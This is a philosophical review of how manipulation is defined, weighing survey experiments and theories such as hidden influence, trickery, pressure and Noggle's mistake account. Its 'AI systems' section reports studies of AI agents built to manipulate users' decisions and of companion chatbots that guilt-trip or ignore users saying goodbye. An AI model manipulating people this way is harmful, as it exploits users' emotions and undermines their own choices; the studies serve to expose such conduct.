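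The study doesn't show that ordinary people are indifferent to trickery. With only a hundred participants, it could easily have missed a real relationship. A campaign about saving energy may also contain too little trickery for people to disagree about. If Dekker had tested a fake letter from the tax office, trickery might have predicted perceived manipulation very well. The participants' own descriptions suggest that trickery is part of their concept of manipulation, even if it didn't explain their reactions to this campaign.

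The positive results appear to support the bypassing account and Klenk's indifference account (Klenk was one of the thesis supervisors), but they also need careful interpretation. Someone who dislikes a campaign may rate it badly on every question, and then ratings of indifference and manipulation will go together even if neither judgement depends on the other. The experimental part of the study gives some support to this worry. Leaving out the reasons made the campaign's makers seem more indifferent and more covert, but it didn't make the campaign seem more manipulative. If perceived indifference makes people see manipulation, an increase in perceived indifference should have increased perceived manipulation too, unless the effect was too small to detect in this sample.

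This also seems to conflict with what Niker and colleagues found about reasons. Their samples were about four times as large, so their result deserves more weight. Both results could still be right, because everybody already knows some reasons for saving energy and can supply them when a campaign doesn't, while the reasons for voting against a particular mayor are much less obvious.

Dekker presents the work as preliminary. The participants were a convenience sample and were unusually well educated. Only two questions measured bypassing, and some of the other scales had limited internal consistency. The thesis is valuable mainly because it tested competing philosophical criteria on the same people. It would be easy to repeat with more participants and a wider range of cases.

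### Does the word criticise?

Linguists can test whether a sentence means something or only suggests it by asking whether the speaker can disclaim it without contradiction. If someone says that Zoe "ate some of the cookies", we assume that she left a few. But the speaker can add "and I don't mean that she left any" without contradiction, so the sentence only suggests that she did. A speaker who calls Tom a bachelor can't add "but I don't mean that he's unmarried" without contradiction, because being unmarried is part of what "bachelor" means.

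Willemsen and Reuter (2021), in *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, tested thick terms, including "manipulative". Their 779 participants read statements by a speaker named Sally. In some, she used a negative word about someone or their behaviour and then denied that she was saying anything negative. Participants rated from 1 to 9 whether Sally contradicted herself.

For six negative words (cowardly, cruel, manipulative, rude, selfish and vicious), the average rating was 7.29 when Sally described behaviour and 7.21 when she described character. Outright contradictions, such as saying that something is a couch but denying that it is furniture, scored almost the same, at 7.33. Statements that only took back a suggestion scored about 3. Positive words, such as "honest" and "friendly", scored around 6, so people find it somewhat easier to call someone honest without praising them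 than to call someone rude without criticising them.

This study is better evidence that "manipulative" is thick than any philosopher's sense of how people talk, but its averages cover six words, and "cruel" may be harder to use neutrally than "manipulative". The study also tested the adjective, while many of the neutral uses philosophers cite involve the verb. An experimenter who happily says she manipulates her subjects' mood would probably dislike being called manipulative. Willemsen and Reuter also point out that a criticism can be hard to take back without being part of a word's meaning, because speakers may presuppose it instead.

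The result supports only the weaker version of the claim about thickness, because Sally denied saying anything negative. She did not say "it was manipulative, but it was the right thing to do", which most of us would want to say about the interrogator in the bomb case. If people also found that sentence contradictory, the view that "manipulation" simply means "wrongful influence" would look much stronger.

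The ratings that Niker and colleagues collected suggest that "manipulative" is not just another word for "objectionable". Ratings of manipulativeness and objectionableness had correlations of 0.62 in the voting story and 0.55 in the eating story, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. But in the eating story, a trusted source lowered objections more than reasons did (weights of −11 and −7.2), while reasons had a slightly larger effect on manipulativeness. These differences are small, but we would expect them if the word had some descriptive content of its own.

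People's opinion of the outcome may matter as well. The business researchers Barlow and Johnson asked consumers to think about a "marketing ray gun", an imaginary device that changes people's behaviour without any persuasive message. Their preliminary results suggest that consumers are sensitive to manipulative tactics only when they dislike what a campaign would achieve. People may not see a tactic as manipulative when they like its goal, or they may see the manipulation and not mind it. To find out which, researchers would have to ask separately whether something is manipulation and whether it is acceptable.

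### People who see manipulation where there is none

Ordinary judgements about manipulation can also be wrong. Khon, Johnson and Hang (2021), in *Lay Theories of Manipulation*, asked why some consumers think marketers can easily manipulate them when persuading people is very hard. They found that consumers with a strong desire to make sense of the world were more likely to perceive persuasion, both where it existed and where it did not. People who were good at making sense of things made fewer such mistakes. Another version of the paper, with the same title, combines three studies in a meta-analysis and reports that consumers with a stronger desire to make sense of the world also believe manipulation is more effective.

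Consumers also believed less strongly in marketers' power when they thought about themselves instead of other consumers, and when they read concrete descriptions instead of abstract ones, but both effects appeared only among people with less of this desire. People may therefore report more manipulation when asked whether advertisers manipulate the public than when asked whether yesterday's shampoo advert manipulated them.

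Survey answers may reflect people's beliefs about the facts as well as their concept of manipulation, which makes it hard to derive a definition from them. Suppose a woman says that advertising is manipulative but, when she reviews the advertisements she saw this week, finds none of them manipulative. She may share the usual concept of manipulation but be mistaken about the facts, for example by overestimating how well advertising works. Most of these questions concern whether someone is trying to persuade and whether it will work, and people can disagree about both while meaning the same thing by "manipulative".

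### Freedom and blame

Other experiments test what people infer about someone who has been manipulated into acting. They grew out of the debate about free will, and the manipulators in them attempt much more than Irving does.

In *Manipulating morality*, Phillips and Shaw (2015) told 78 Americans about a country that runs short of food, where hungry industrial workers raid a village, steal its food and kill innocent people. In one version, the government causes the shortage on purpose, as part of a secret plan to make the workers attack. In the other, it destroys the food by accident and is horrified by the result. The workers know nothing about any plan, so they face the same situation in both versions. Participants blamed the workers less when the government had intended the raid (an average blame rating of 4.35, against 5.32).

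The effect depended on a precise match between the plan and the act. In a second study, with 334 people, the government always planned an attack on one particular village. Participants blamed the workers a little less when the workers attacked that village than when they attacked another one (3.89 against 4.27), but blamed the government about equally in both versions. So participants can't simply have shifted blame from the workers to the government.

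Phillips and Shaw argue that a third party's intention changes how people think about causes. When someone acts as the third party planned, people see the third party as having *made* them act. In two further studies, with 189 and 405 people and three additional stories, this judgement helped to explain why participants blamed the person who acted less, while judgements that the third party was bad or had acted wrongly did not. After a final study of 300 people, Phillips and Shaw rejected the idea that participants merely imagined a more desperate situation when the third party intended the act.

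These results suggest that people care about a manipulator's intention even when it makes no difference to what the target experiences, which bears on whether a manipulator must intend to manipulate. But participants never had to say whether the government manipulated the workers. The case is also odd, because the government starves the workers and lets them hear that a nearby village has food, rather than flattering them, lying to them or playing on their guilt.

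Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, tried to find out which part of manipulation lowers the target's responsibility. In one of their six stories, a tourist at the top of a skyscraper drops a pill into a businessman's coffee. The drug makes the businessman desperately want to kill someone, so he knocks over a table and kills Cedric, who was having breakfast. In the comparison story, a pigeon drops a nut into the coffee. The coffee splashes the businessman, and he would rather kill somebody than be scalded.

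The first experiment, with 480 Americans, confirmed that full manipulation lowers the responsibility people attribute to the manipulated person. Six more experiments varied the details one at a time, such as whether the person who starts the chain of events acts intentionally, foresees the other person's action or intends the death. The last one compared manipulators who change the target's surroundings with manipulators who bypass the target's mind, for example with a drug. Bypassing appeared to reduce attributed responsibility the most.

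"Bypassing" means something much stronger in these experiments than in most discussions of everyday manipulation, so the results support the bypassing account less than they seem to. The pill creates a murderous desire out of nothing. Someone who lets a stranger go first at the photocopier because the stranger "has to make some copies" may not have thought very hard, but he still made the decision himself. The experiments show that people excuse a person when someone else has bypassed their mind entirely. They leave open whether people would excuse someone who did something wrong after a clever appeal to vanity.

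*What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* (Sripada 2011) examines a case somewhat closer to ordinary life, in which a manipulator indoctrinates a victim with a whole set of desires and values. Philosophers who think that free will is incompatible with determinism say that we judge the victim unfree because someone else is the ultimate source of what he does. Their opponents say that we do so because his ability to think and choose has been damaged. Sripada measured how ordinary people understood such cases and tested statistically which of their beliefs explained the judgement that the victim was unfree.

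The results favoured the second explanation. The more people believed that the victim had suffered either of two kinds of damage, the more they judged him unfree. One is corrupted information, as when he has only ever heard bad things about the woman he ends up killing. The other is conflict with his "deep self", the values he really holds beneath those that the manipulator has instilled.

The part about corrupted information carries over best to everyday manipulation, since every successful liar corrupts somebody's information a little. But a guilt trip can work even if Tonya knows all the relevant facts, and if she gives in because she really cares about Irving, she doesn't act against her deep self either. If people reason about everyday cases as they did about indoctrination, a simple prediction to test is that they will think a lie takes away more of Tonya's freedom than a guilt trip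 does, even if they call both manipulation.

The 961 people in *Folk beliefs about where manipulation outside of awareness occurs* thought they had kept some free choice, perhaps because most of them had been thinking about things like advertising, which leaves a person's values and most of her information intact. Another possible explanation is that people are reluctant to think that others control them. The experiments on blame can't show which explanation is right, because they all ask about somebody else.

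### AI systems

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) describes an experiment in which 233 people made financial or emotional decisions with the help of an AI agent. The agent was either neutral, built to manipulate them, or built to manipulate them and equipped with explicit psychological strategies. Afterwards, between 2.6 and 28.9 per cent of participants, depending on the group, reported signs of influence, such as a feeling that the agent had an ulterior motive. The highest figure was for a group that used the agent with explicit strategies, so even there about seven in ten people reported nothing. Answers differed reliably between the three kinds of agent in the financial tasks but not in the emotional ones.

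The agents' methods may explain why so few people noticed. The most common strategy was "pleasure induction", which made up 30 per cent of the strategies recorded in the financial tasks and 46 per cent in the emotional ones. Guilt trips made up only 2 and 5 per cent. A guilt trip is unpleasant and easy to recognise, but few people look for an ulterior motive behind a pleasant conversation. Because noticing influence is different from classifying it, the researchers could have learned about the participants' concept only by explaining what the agent was doing and then asking whether that was manipulation.

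In other AI research, the researchers classify the replies themselves. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), they said goodbye to chatbots on six companion apps and collected 1,200 replies. Two coders sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics, which included suggesting that the user's departure would hurt the chatbot, pressing the user with questions, and carrying on as if the user had never said goodbye. Suggesting that the chatbot would be hurt resembles the emotional blackmail on Noggle's list. Ignoring a goodbye is less obviously manipulative, since a user could easily think the chatbot was just rude or badly made.

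### What nobody asked the participants

Some of these researchers asked people how manipulative something was, but only in a few situations that the researchers had written themselves. We can't tell from a rating of 60 out of 100 for a persuasive acquaintance whether the participant would say "he manipulated me". None of the experiments described here had people pick out the manipulation from a varied list, such as Noggle's ten tactics. Such a study could easily include the smile for the grouchy landlord and Smith's lie about the market, two cases philosophers disagree about.

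It would be just as simple to test whether people think manipulation must be hidden. All participants could read about the same guilt trip, but half would be told that Tonya knows exactly what Irving is doing. Researchers could then ask whether he manipulates her and, separately, whether he does anything wrong. Adding a version with the bomb would show whether people who approve of Irving's goal stop calling his behavior manipulation, or still call it manipulation but excuse him.

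The choice of participants is another limitation. Many of these experiments recruited Americans through a website that pays people small sums for short tasks. Osman and Bechlivanidis reached people in many more countries, but asked about one kind of manipulation. Klenk asks whether different groups with a stake in the matter use different criteria, and whether people ever consent to manipulation. He also imagines a generative AI system that changes its users' views about what counts as manipulation. A survey of those users would accurately describe their concept, but the system would have influenced the standard used to judge its own behaviour.

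## Do definitions based on how the influence works fit ordinary judgements?

Philosophers have mostly tested their definitions of manipulation against their own judgements about cases, not against survey answers. The most popular definitions describe how the influence works: the target doesn't notice it, or it gets around her reasoning, tricks her or pressures her. Each of these definitions fits some of Irving's tactics very well and others poorly.

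### Influence the target doesn't notice

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives the best-known version of the hidden influence account. It defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting vulnerabilities in their decision-making. An influence is covert if the person isn't conscious of it and couldn't easily become conscious of it, even if they tried to work out what was affecting them.

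This definition fits the way people talk about puppet masters. Susser and colleagues say that we feel played when we find out someone has manipulated us, because we realise we didn't understand our own motives at the time. The definition also separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which normally happen in the open.

Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* (2022) explains why that separation is worth having, although Klenk rejects the account. Suppose the target sees what the manipulator is doing and does what he wants anyway. If she does so willingly, it is hard to say what is wrong with the influence, and if she can't help it, the influence looks like coercion. Either way, manipulation no longer seems to be a separate category. Requiring manipulation to be hidden avoids this problem by excluding such cases.

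But a lot of manipulation seems to happen openly. In a case that Klenk takes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father Mike thinks is too dangerous. Over a weekend he keeps telling her that she will make her parents sick with fear, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. Mike doesn't disguise what he is doing, and neither does a teenager who nags her parents for a new phone.

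Klenk adds two commercial examples, each open to an objection that doesn't apply to Mike's guilt trip. An estate agent fills a house with the smell of freshly baked cookies before a viewing, and the buyers warm to the house even though they know why he did it. A company makes its subscription so tiring to cancel that customers give up, fully aware of what is wearing them down. The cookies are the weaker counterexample, since a buyer can know about the trick without knowing how much of her enthusiasm comes from the smell. The subscription company hides nothing, but some people might call its cancellation process obstructive rather than manipulative.

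Susser and colleagues suspect that someone who openly uses guilt to pressure another person has usually tried to hide his strategy and failed. They would call him manipulative because he attempts manipulation, but would say he succeeds only if the target is unaware of it. That explanation doesn't fit Mike, who doesn't try to hide his strategy. A defender could say the influence is still hidden because Janice can't tell exactly how guilt affects her decision, but then a sad film or a friend's good news would also influence us covertly, since hardly anyone can tell exactly how an emotion affects a decision.

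Another defence, adopted by the philosopher Radim Bělohrad, is to reclassify open manipulation as coercion. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, gives a good reason to reject it. Drug companies often choose attractive sales representatives to visit doctors. The doctors know why the representatives are charming, yet the charm still affects what they prescribe. It would be absurd to say that the companies coerce them. Cohen also points out that coercion normally excuses people, whereas people don't accept open seduction as an excuse for adultery.

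A definition that requires only the manipulator's intention to be hidden fits Iago and a salesman who poses as a neutral adviser. It doesn't fit nagging or peer pressure, since parents know what their nagging teenager wants, and a boy whose friends press him to smoke knows that they want him to smoke. The political theorist Gregory Whitfield requires only that manipulators be able to plausibly deny their intentions. Noggle replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that nagging and peer pressure don't seem to depend on that either.

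Klenk also objects that, on this account, the influence would not have been manipulation if the target had noticed it. He thinks that whether someone manipulates should depend on what that person does, not on how alert the target is. This objection is less persuasive than the counterexamples. Deceiving someone also depends on the victim, since a liar whom nobody believes has only tried to deceive. A word for successful influence can reasonably work the same way, and Susser and colleagues can still criticise someone who tries to manipulate and fails.

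### Getting around reason

Another natural idea is that manipulation, unlike rational persuasion, bypasses the target's reasoning. It has some support from surveys, since people in the study by Niker and colleagues judged an influence less manipulative when it came with reasons. But it is hard to explain what "bypassing" means.

Read literally, a definition of manipulation as influence that bypasses reasoning leaves out nearly all everyday manipulation. As Noggle points out, none of Irving's ten tactics completely bypasses Tonya's reasoning. She thinks about her guilt, her fear and his sulking, and then decides. The definition would fit subliminal advertising if it were as powerful as many people believe. A flashed message would then send you to the fridge for a Coke without any thought on your part, and that would surely be manipulation.

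The philosopher Joseph Raz offers a looser formulation. Manipulation, unlike coercion, does not interfere with a person's options but instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". If any non-rational influence counts as perverting a decision, this formulation covers guilt trips and charm. Unfortunately, it also covers showing a gruesome picture of what smoking does to the lungs to a smoker who already knows the facts, and moral appeals such as asking a child how she would feel if someone took her toys.

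Testimony raises a similar problem. If a stranger tells you that the next train leaves at noon, you probably just believe him. Klenk argues that this bypasses conscious deliberation, yet telling people train times isn't manipulation. One could answer that it is rational to trust a credible source, whether or not you stop to think. That seems right, but it means that what matters is whether the target responds well to reasons, rather than whether she deliberates.

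We might also widen "reason" to include fitting emotions, so that the smoker's fear counts as a rational response to the picture. The definition would no longer count every emotional appeal as manipulation. But we would have to say which emotional appeals respect reason, and this is very close to the question we started with.

### Making reasoning go wrong

Several philosophers now say that manipulation damages a person's reasoning instead of bypassing it. Jason Hanna suggests that at least some manipulation is the intentional use of non-rational means that make the target's deliberation worse. Moti Gorin describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, even if the target's rational capacities work normally. Massimo Renzo (2025) holds that a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons for action, to make her either fail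 to do what she has reason to do or do it for the wrong reason.

These definitions correctly don't count testimony as manipulation, since an honest answer about train times helps you respond to your reasons. They can also exclude the picture on the cigarette packet if smokers tend to think too little about the danger, because a vivid reminder then helps them deliberate better.

Renzo's last clause helps with cases where manipulation has a good result. Suppose Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into sticking to her decision. She does what she has reason to do, so a definition based only on her choice would leave this case out. Renzo can include it if Irving intends her to stay away for some irrelevant reason, such as a wish to please him. But the clause could also bring back a false positive. A smoker who quits because the picture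 disgusts him, and not because of the risk to his health, arguably does the right thing for the wrong reason. Renzo would have to show that the people who chose the picture did not intend to undermine the smoker's efforts to respond to his reasons.

Peer pressure is a harder case for these definitions. Suppose a group of teenagers makes it clear that they will drop a friend who won't smoke. He cares about their friendship, so this gives him a new reason to smoke, and he responds to it. He falls short of what he has reason to do if we consider his health, but perhaps not if we consider only what matters most to him at fifteen. Noggle makes the general point that reasons can be objective or subjective, moral or prudential, and that we can't properly evaluate these definitions until their defenders say which reasons they mean.

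### Trickery

Noggle's 1996 definition is more specific about what goes wrong. It rests on the idea that beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and our attention should go to what is relevant to the choice. To manipulate someone is to try to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of these ideals. Deceiving someone is one way to do this. Other ways include frightening them more than the facts justify and getting them to dwell on something unimportant.

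Other philosophers have proposed similar definitions. For Claudia Mills, a manipulator knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. Barnhill adopts Noggle's idea of ideals but adds that the target must fall short of them in ways that are not in the target's self-interest, either typically or in the present context. All these definitions fit Iago well, because he gives Othello false beliefs, baseless suspicions and a murderous jealousy. They also fit gaslighting, which gives someone a mistaken view of how reliable her own judgement is.

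Mike guilt-trips Janice, and he thinks it is entirely appropriate for her to feel extremely guilty. Whether he manipulates her depends on which standard we use to judge her guilt. Noggle's 1996 definition uses the influencer's standards, so Mike doesn't manipulate her. By an objective standard, he does manipulate her if her guilt really is excessive. Barnhill thinks our use of the word "manipulation" is inconsistent on this point.

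Pressure is a more serious problem for the trickery account. Suppose Irving tells Tonya that he will sulk for a week if she sticks to her plan, and he means it. Her belief that he will sulk is true, and her wish to avoid a miserable week is sensible. He is emotionally blackmailing her without tricking her. Nagging, peer pressure and some charm offensives also seem to work without trickery.

The philosopher Michael Cholbi offers a partial remedy. Resisting temptation can exhaust people until they form intentions that don't reflect their considered values, and we could count such an intention as another kind of faulty mental state. This helps with nagging and the tiring subscription, but not with Tonya, who may not be exhausted when she decides to give in rather than face a week of sulking.

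### How much manipulation is deception?

If manipulation were always trickery in the narrow sense of causing false beliefs, it would simply be deception. Bělohrad argues that all manipulation is deceptive because manipulators always conceal their real intentions and so give their targets a false belief about them. The trickery and hidden influence accounts instead treat deception as one kind of manipulation among others. Susser and colleagues, for instance, say that someone who gets his partner to clean the house by pretending that his mother is coming to visit manipulates her by planting a false belief. Cohen rejects both positions and argues that manipulation and deception only partly overlap.

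Cohen argues against Bělohrad with the example of a mother who objects to one of her daughter's decisions by bringing up how hard it was to raise her. The daughter sees through this at once but admits that it works on her anyway. Bělohrad replies that the test is whether the mother could state her intention outright and still succeed. Cohen answers that placebo pills can help patients even when the doctor explains what they are. This is a weak example, because few of us would say that a doctor manipulates a patient by openly offering her a placebo. The mother is a better example, since her intention is obvious without her stating it and she therefore doesn't have to deceive anyone about it.

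Cohen also argues that someone can manipulate secretly without deceiving. In Cohen's example, Isaac, once a proud carpenter, has felt worthless since his stroke. His neighbour Nicole needs a shelf and was about to buy one, but to make him feel useful she asks him to build it, playing on his pride and his fondness for her. Isaac wrongly believes that she came because she needed his help. Cohen says she doesn't deceive him, since everything she told him was true and neighbours don't owe each other a full account of their motives. This seems fair, but many people would say that Nicole was tactful, not manipulative. If they are right, the case doesn't show that manipulation can be secret without being deceptive.

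In another of Cohen's examples, a company makes its tranquillisers blue because people associate the colour with calm, and customers come to believe, falsely, that the pills are stronger than a rival's orange ones. Cohen argues that this isn't deception because the colour doesn't express a statement that could be false. But people can deceive without making statements, for instance by packing a suitcase in front of someone to make her think they are leaving. The two cases do differ in a way that helps Cohen, because packing a suitcase is good evidence of a trip, whereas a pill's colour isn't evidence of its strength.

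Some deceptions, by contrast, don't look like manipulation, such as Smith's curt lie about the way to the market. Cohen adds the case of Larry, who answers people's questions with beautiful made-up stories for the pleasure of it and doesn't care how they affect anyone. Cohen thinks Larry deceives his listeners but doesn't manipulate them, because manipulation requires at least trying to influence someone. Cohen admits that his analysis of Smith's case is not a decisive proof.

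Cohen's explanation of the case is still useful. A liar needs no insight into the listener's mind, because he states the falsehood directly, but someone who misleads you with the truth has to anticipate how you will interpret it. A car dealer who has owned a car for two days and says "I've never had a single complaint about this car" is relying on you to draw the wrong conclusion. If Cohen is right, the dealer is a better example of deceptive manipulation than the ordinary liar, and any definition that counts every lie as manipulation is too broad.

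### Pressure short of coercion

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave one of the earliest philosophical accounts of manipulation in their 1986 book on informed consent. They describe a doctor who lets a patient know he will be upset if she doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced she needs it, but she feels intimidated and wants to stay on good terms with him, so she agrees. Refusing would be awkward but not overwhelmingly difficult. Faden and her colleagues place such cases between persuasion and coercion and call them manipulation.

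To define manipulation as pressure, we need an upper limit on the pressure. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver suggest that coercion begins when the incentives are so strong that we couldn't reasonably expect any rational person to resist them. Manipulation would then be pressure below that level. This definition fits emotional blackmail, nagging and peer pressure, the tactics the trickery account handles worst.

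Defining manipulation as pressure fails just as clearly with pure deception. Iago manipulates Othello by dropping hints, planting a handkerchief and exploiting his jealousy, without pressing him to do anything. The blue pills don't put pressure on anyone either.

The definition is also too broad. When a close friend says she will be hurt if you miss her wedding, you will probably find it awkward to refuse. But she hasn't manipulated you by telling you the truth about something so important to her. Noggle describes a person who keeps offering good arguments after you have asked him to stop. He is overbearing, and you may give in to get rid of him, but "manipulative" seems the wrong word.

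As Noggle notes, most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that some manipulation consists of it, so Iago's being a manipulator doesn't refute them. The wedding is still a problem for any who think non-coercive pressure is always enough for manipulation.

### Trickery or pressure

Since the trickery and pressure accounts fail in opposite cases, a natural response is to combine them. Joel Rudinow did something like this in 1978. He first proposed that a manipulator uses deception or pressure, or plays on a supposed weakness of the target. He then decided that pressure is manipulative only if the manipulator aims it at a weakness that he expects will leave the target unable to resist, so his final definition includes only deception and playing on a supposed weakness.

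The restriction is an improvement. Your friend isn't exploiting a weakness when she says that your absence from her wedding would hurt her, but the mother in Cohen's example knowingly exploits a particular weakness of her daughter's.

A definition based on how the influence works has to count either deception or pressure alone as enough for manipulation. Patricia Greenspan describes manipulation as partly coercion and partly deception. Many manipulators do use both, like the teenager who exaggerates how much everyone will despise a friend for not smoking. But if manipulation required both, we would have to exclude Iago because he applies no pressure and Irving because he is honest about his sulking.

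A definition that joins two accounts with "or" doesn't explain what trickery and pressure have in common, or why we use one word for both. It also has the false positives of its parts. If every lie is trickery, Smith's lie is manipulation, however carefully we define pressure. Klenk mentions that we could soften this by treating the items on the list as signs of a family resemblance, so that no single item is sufficient. The result is close to a cluster account such as Cohen's, and it no longer gives a definite answer in every case.

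A list is also harder to use in practice, because a designer who wants to avoid manipulation has to check each item separately. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024) adds that the items can conflict: if a list includes both covertness and harm, making an influence more transparent may conflict with preventing harm. It may also be wrong to give all forms of manipulation the same moral or legal response if they have nothing in common.

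The definition could be correct despite these drawbacks. People long used the word "jade" for two different minerals, and a correct account of jade has to mention both. Manipulation could likewise include different kinds of influence with no common factor. Noggle thinks we should accept this conclusion only reluctantly, after a serious search for a common factor, and he has proposed one himself.

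### Giving in against your better judgement

Noggle's book *Manipulation* (2025) starts from a mixed list that includes gaslighting, misdirection, nagging and emotional blackmail. On his mistake account, these all influence people by getting them to make a mistake. Trickery gets someone to adopt a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or an excessive fear. Pressure gets someone to act akratically (against their better judgement).

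Suppose a daughter nags her parents for weeks to buy her a new phone. They still think she is too young for one, but they are tired and want some peace, so they buy it. On Noggle's view they have made a mistake even if all their beliefs are true, because they did something they thought they shouldn't do. The same goes for a customer who knows she ought to cancel her subscription but gives up on the fourth page of questions. The account has an advantage here because it covers both trickery and pressure and gives a reason for grouping them together.

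In his encyclopedia entry, Noggle concedes that the key claim about pressure may not convince everyone, and cites Cohen's book. An example from Barnhill, which Cohen uses in a 2023 paper, illustrates the difficulty. You and your partner are discussing whether to take the family camping, and you don't want to go. Your partner calls out, "Hey kids! Who wants to go on a camping trip?" The children cheer. You now judge, correctly, that it is better to go than to disappoint them.

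Your partner has manipulated you with pressure, but you haven't acted against your better judgement, because your partner made going the better choice and you noticed. You haven't acquired a false belief or an inappropriate emotion either, so it is hard to say what mistake you have made.

Many people in your position would say "you manipulated me into this", which counts against a defender who denies that this is manipulation and says your partner only made an unfair move in a negotiation. The defender could also look for a subtler mistake, such as giving too much weight to a disappointment the children would soon have forgotten. But you judged correctly in the example as described, and such a case is easy to imagine. Tonya's decision to avoid a week of sulking raises the same problem.

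Noggle and Cohen are still arguing about this. De Marco and Davies announced in *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert* that Noggle and Cohen would respond to each other's views in a September 2026 issue, and that comments from four more philosophers would follow in March 2027.

### Eight cases compared

The table compares eight cases with the main definitions. "Bypassing" here means bypassing conscious deliberation, and "pressure" means any pressure short of coercion. The last column mostly records philosophers' intuitions and rarely survey data.

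| Case | Hidden influence | Bypassing | Trickery | Pressure | Trickery or pressure | Mistake | Ordinary verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iago makes Othello jealous | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Manipulation |
| Mike openly makes Janice feel guilty | No | Partly | If her guilt is excessive | Yes | Yes | If her guilt is excessive or she cancels against her judgement | Manipulation |
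| A teenager nags for a phone | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | If the parents give in against their judgement | Probably manipulation |
| An agent bakes cookies, and buyers know why | No | Yes | Perhaps | No | Perhaps | Perhaps | Manipulation |
| A company makes cancelling tiring | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | If the customer gives up against her judgement | Probably manipulation |
| A stranger truthfully tells you a train time | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | Not manipulation |
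| A picture shows smokers a danger they know about | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | Not manipulation |
| Smith lies to get rid of a stranger | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Disputed |

The entries for the cookies depend on what the smell does. If it makes buyers feel at home in a house that doesn't suit them, the agent gets them to adopt a faulty attitude. If it only makes a pleasant house more pleasant to visit, it is hard to identify a faulty attitude, and the agent's behaviour is more like wearing a suit to an interview.

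"Trickery or pressure" matches the verdicts best, but philosophers combined the two after noticing which cases each one missed, so the definition was likely to fit the familiar examples. It does less well with the case of the friend and her wedding, which the table leaves out. A fairer test would use new cases, with verdicts from people who have no theory to defend.

The mistake account has the most entries that begin with "if", because it depends on what happens in the target's mind. Suppose two teenagers nag their parents for the same phone in the same words. One couple gives in against their better judgement, while the other decides that peace is worth the money. On the mistake account, only the first couple is manipulated, but most of us would probably describe both teenagers the same way.

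The words used to influence someone may not show whether the influence is manipulative. Klenk's example is the sentence "you promised to give it to me!", which could be part of a manipulative guilt trip or a fair reminder. He doubts that we can tell which without knowing why the speaker said it. This is one reason some philosophers, including Klenk in his indifference account, define manipulation by the manipulator's aims or attitude.

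## Must a manipulator intend to manipulate?

Klenk's example of unintentional influence is a very tall man who may intimidate people just by walking into a room. Nobody would call him a manipulator for that. Manipulators, by contrast, seem to be trying to achieve something. Philosophers disagree about how much more they must have in mind.

Suppose Irving makes Tonya feel guilty about her plan because he wants her to drop it. He may also intend to lead her astray, for example by making her feel guiltier than he thinks she should, and he may know that he is manipulating her. A definition of manipulation could require only that he aim to affect Tonya in some way, or it could also require the intention to lead her astray, the knowledge, or both. Irving could easily have the aim without the rest if he thinks Tonya deserves to feel dreadful and sees himself as a plain-spoken friend.

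Intending to change someone's decision is easily confused with intending to manipulate them. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), a paper on chatbots and European law, lists three components of manipulation: an intention to change a decision, an incentive to do so, and plausible deniability. It then explains the first component as an intention to manipulate the target into deciding something else. Every honest adviser intends to change decisions. Intending to manipulate is a much stronger requirement, and it makes the definition circular because it uses the word being defined.

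### Manipulating without knowing it

"I'm sorry, I didn't realize I was manipulating you" can be a sensible apology. A man might say it to his sister after she points out that he mentions his bad heart whenever she plans a holiday. It still sounds odder than "I didn't realize I was standing on your foot", because people often stand on someone's foot by accident, while we tend to assume that manipulators know what they are doing.

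The philosopher Marcia Baron's view explains both reactions. She says manipulation can require only "a combination of intent and recklessness", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The manipulator aims to get someone to do what he wants, and is reckless about how he does it. The brother wants his sister to stay at home, so we can't treat his remarks as an accident. But he may never have admitted to himself that he was using his heart to keep her there. Baron thinks a manipulator need not even be aware of having the aim.

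In *Non-Machiavellian Manipulation and the Opacity of Motive*, the philosopher Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who, she thinks, pay her too little attention. In Manne's telling, the presents look like an attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, but Joan doesn't consciously intend that. Manne suggests that people can behave manipulatively even while consciously intending not to.

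Someone who thinks that manipulation requires a conscious intention can consistently deny that Joan manipulates anybody. But this would also rule out many everyday complaints, since we often call people manipulative even when they would sincerely deny it. Joan is a weaker example against the claim that manipulation requires an aim, because if no part of her wanted more attention, she would just be a generous woman with touchy relatives. Her case fits the view in *On Leaving Well Enough Alone*, a philosophical paper about well-meant manipulation, that manipulative behaviour has to be intentional, but that intentional behaviour need not be entirely deliberate or transparent to the person herself.

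Young children also seem to manipulate people before they can form very complicated intentions. A three-year-old may learn that a trembling lip gets her a biscuit, but she probably has no view about which emotions her father ought to feel. Some adults manipulate out of habit. Len Bowers, a professor of psychiatric nursing, describes manipulation as an integral part of how some patients with personality disorders deal with others. Youth or illness may make people less blameworthy for manipulation, but as Noggle remarks in his encyclopedia entry, it would be strange if a theory implied that such people couldn't manipulate at all.

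### Sincere manipulators

Noggle's 1996 definition does require an intention to lead the target astray, as judged by the influencer's own standards. He modelled this on lying. If you tell someone the museum is open because you wrongly believe it is, you haven't lied. Likewise, on his definition, you don't manipulate someone by stirring up a fear you sincerely consider appropriate. Noggle accepted that a sincere racist who incites racial fears may therefore not be acting manipulatively. The same may be true of children who sulk because they believe they are entitled to more attention. Joan presumably thinks her relatives ought to feel guilty, so on this definition she wouldn't be manipulating them either.

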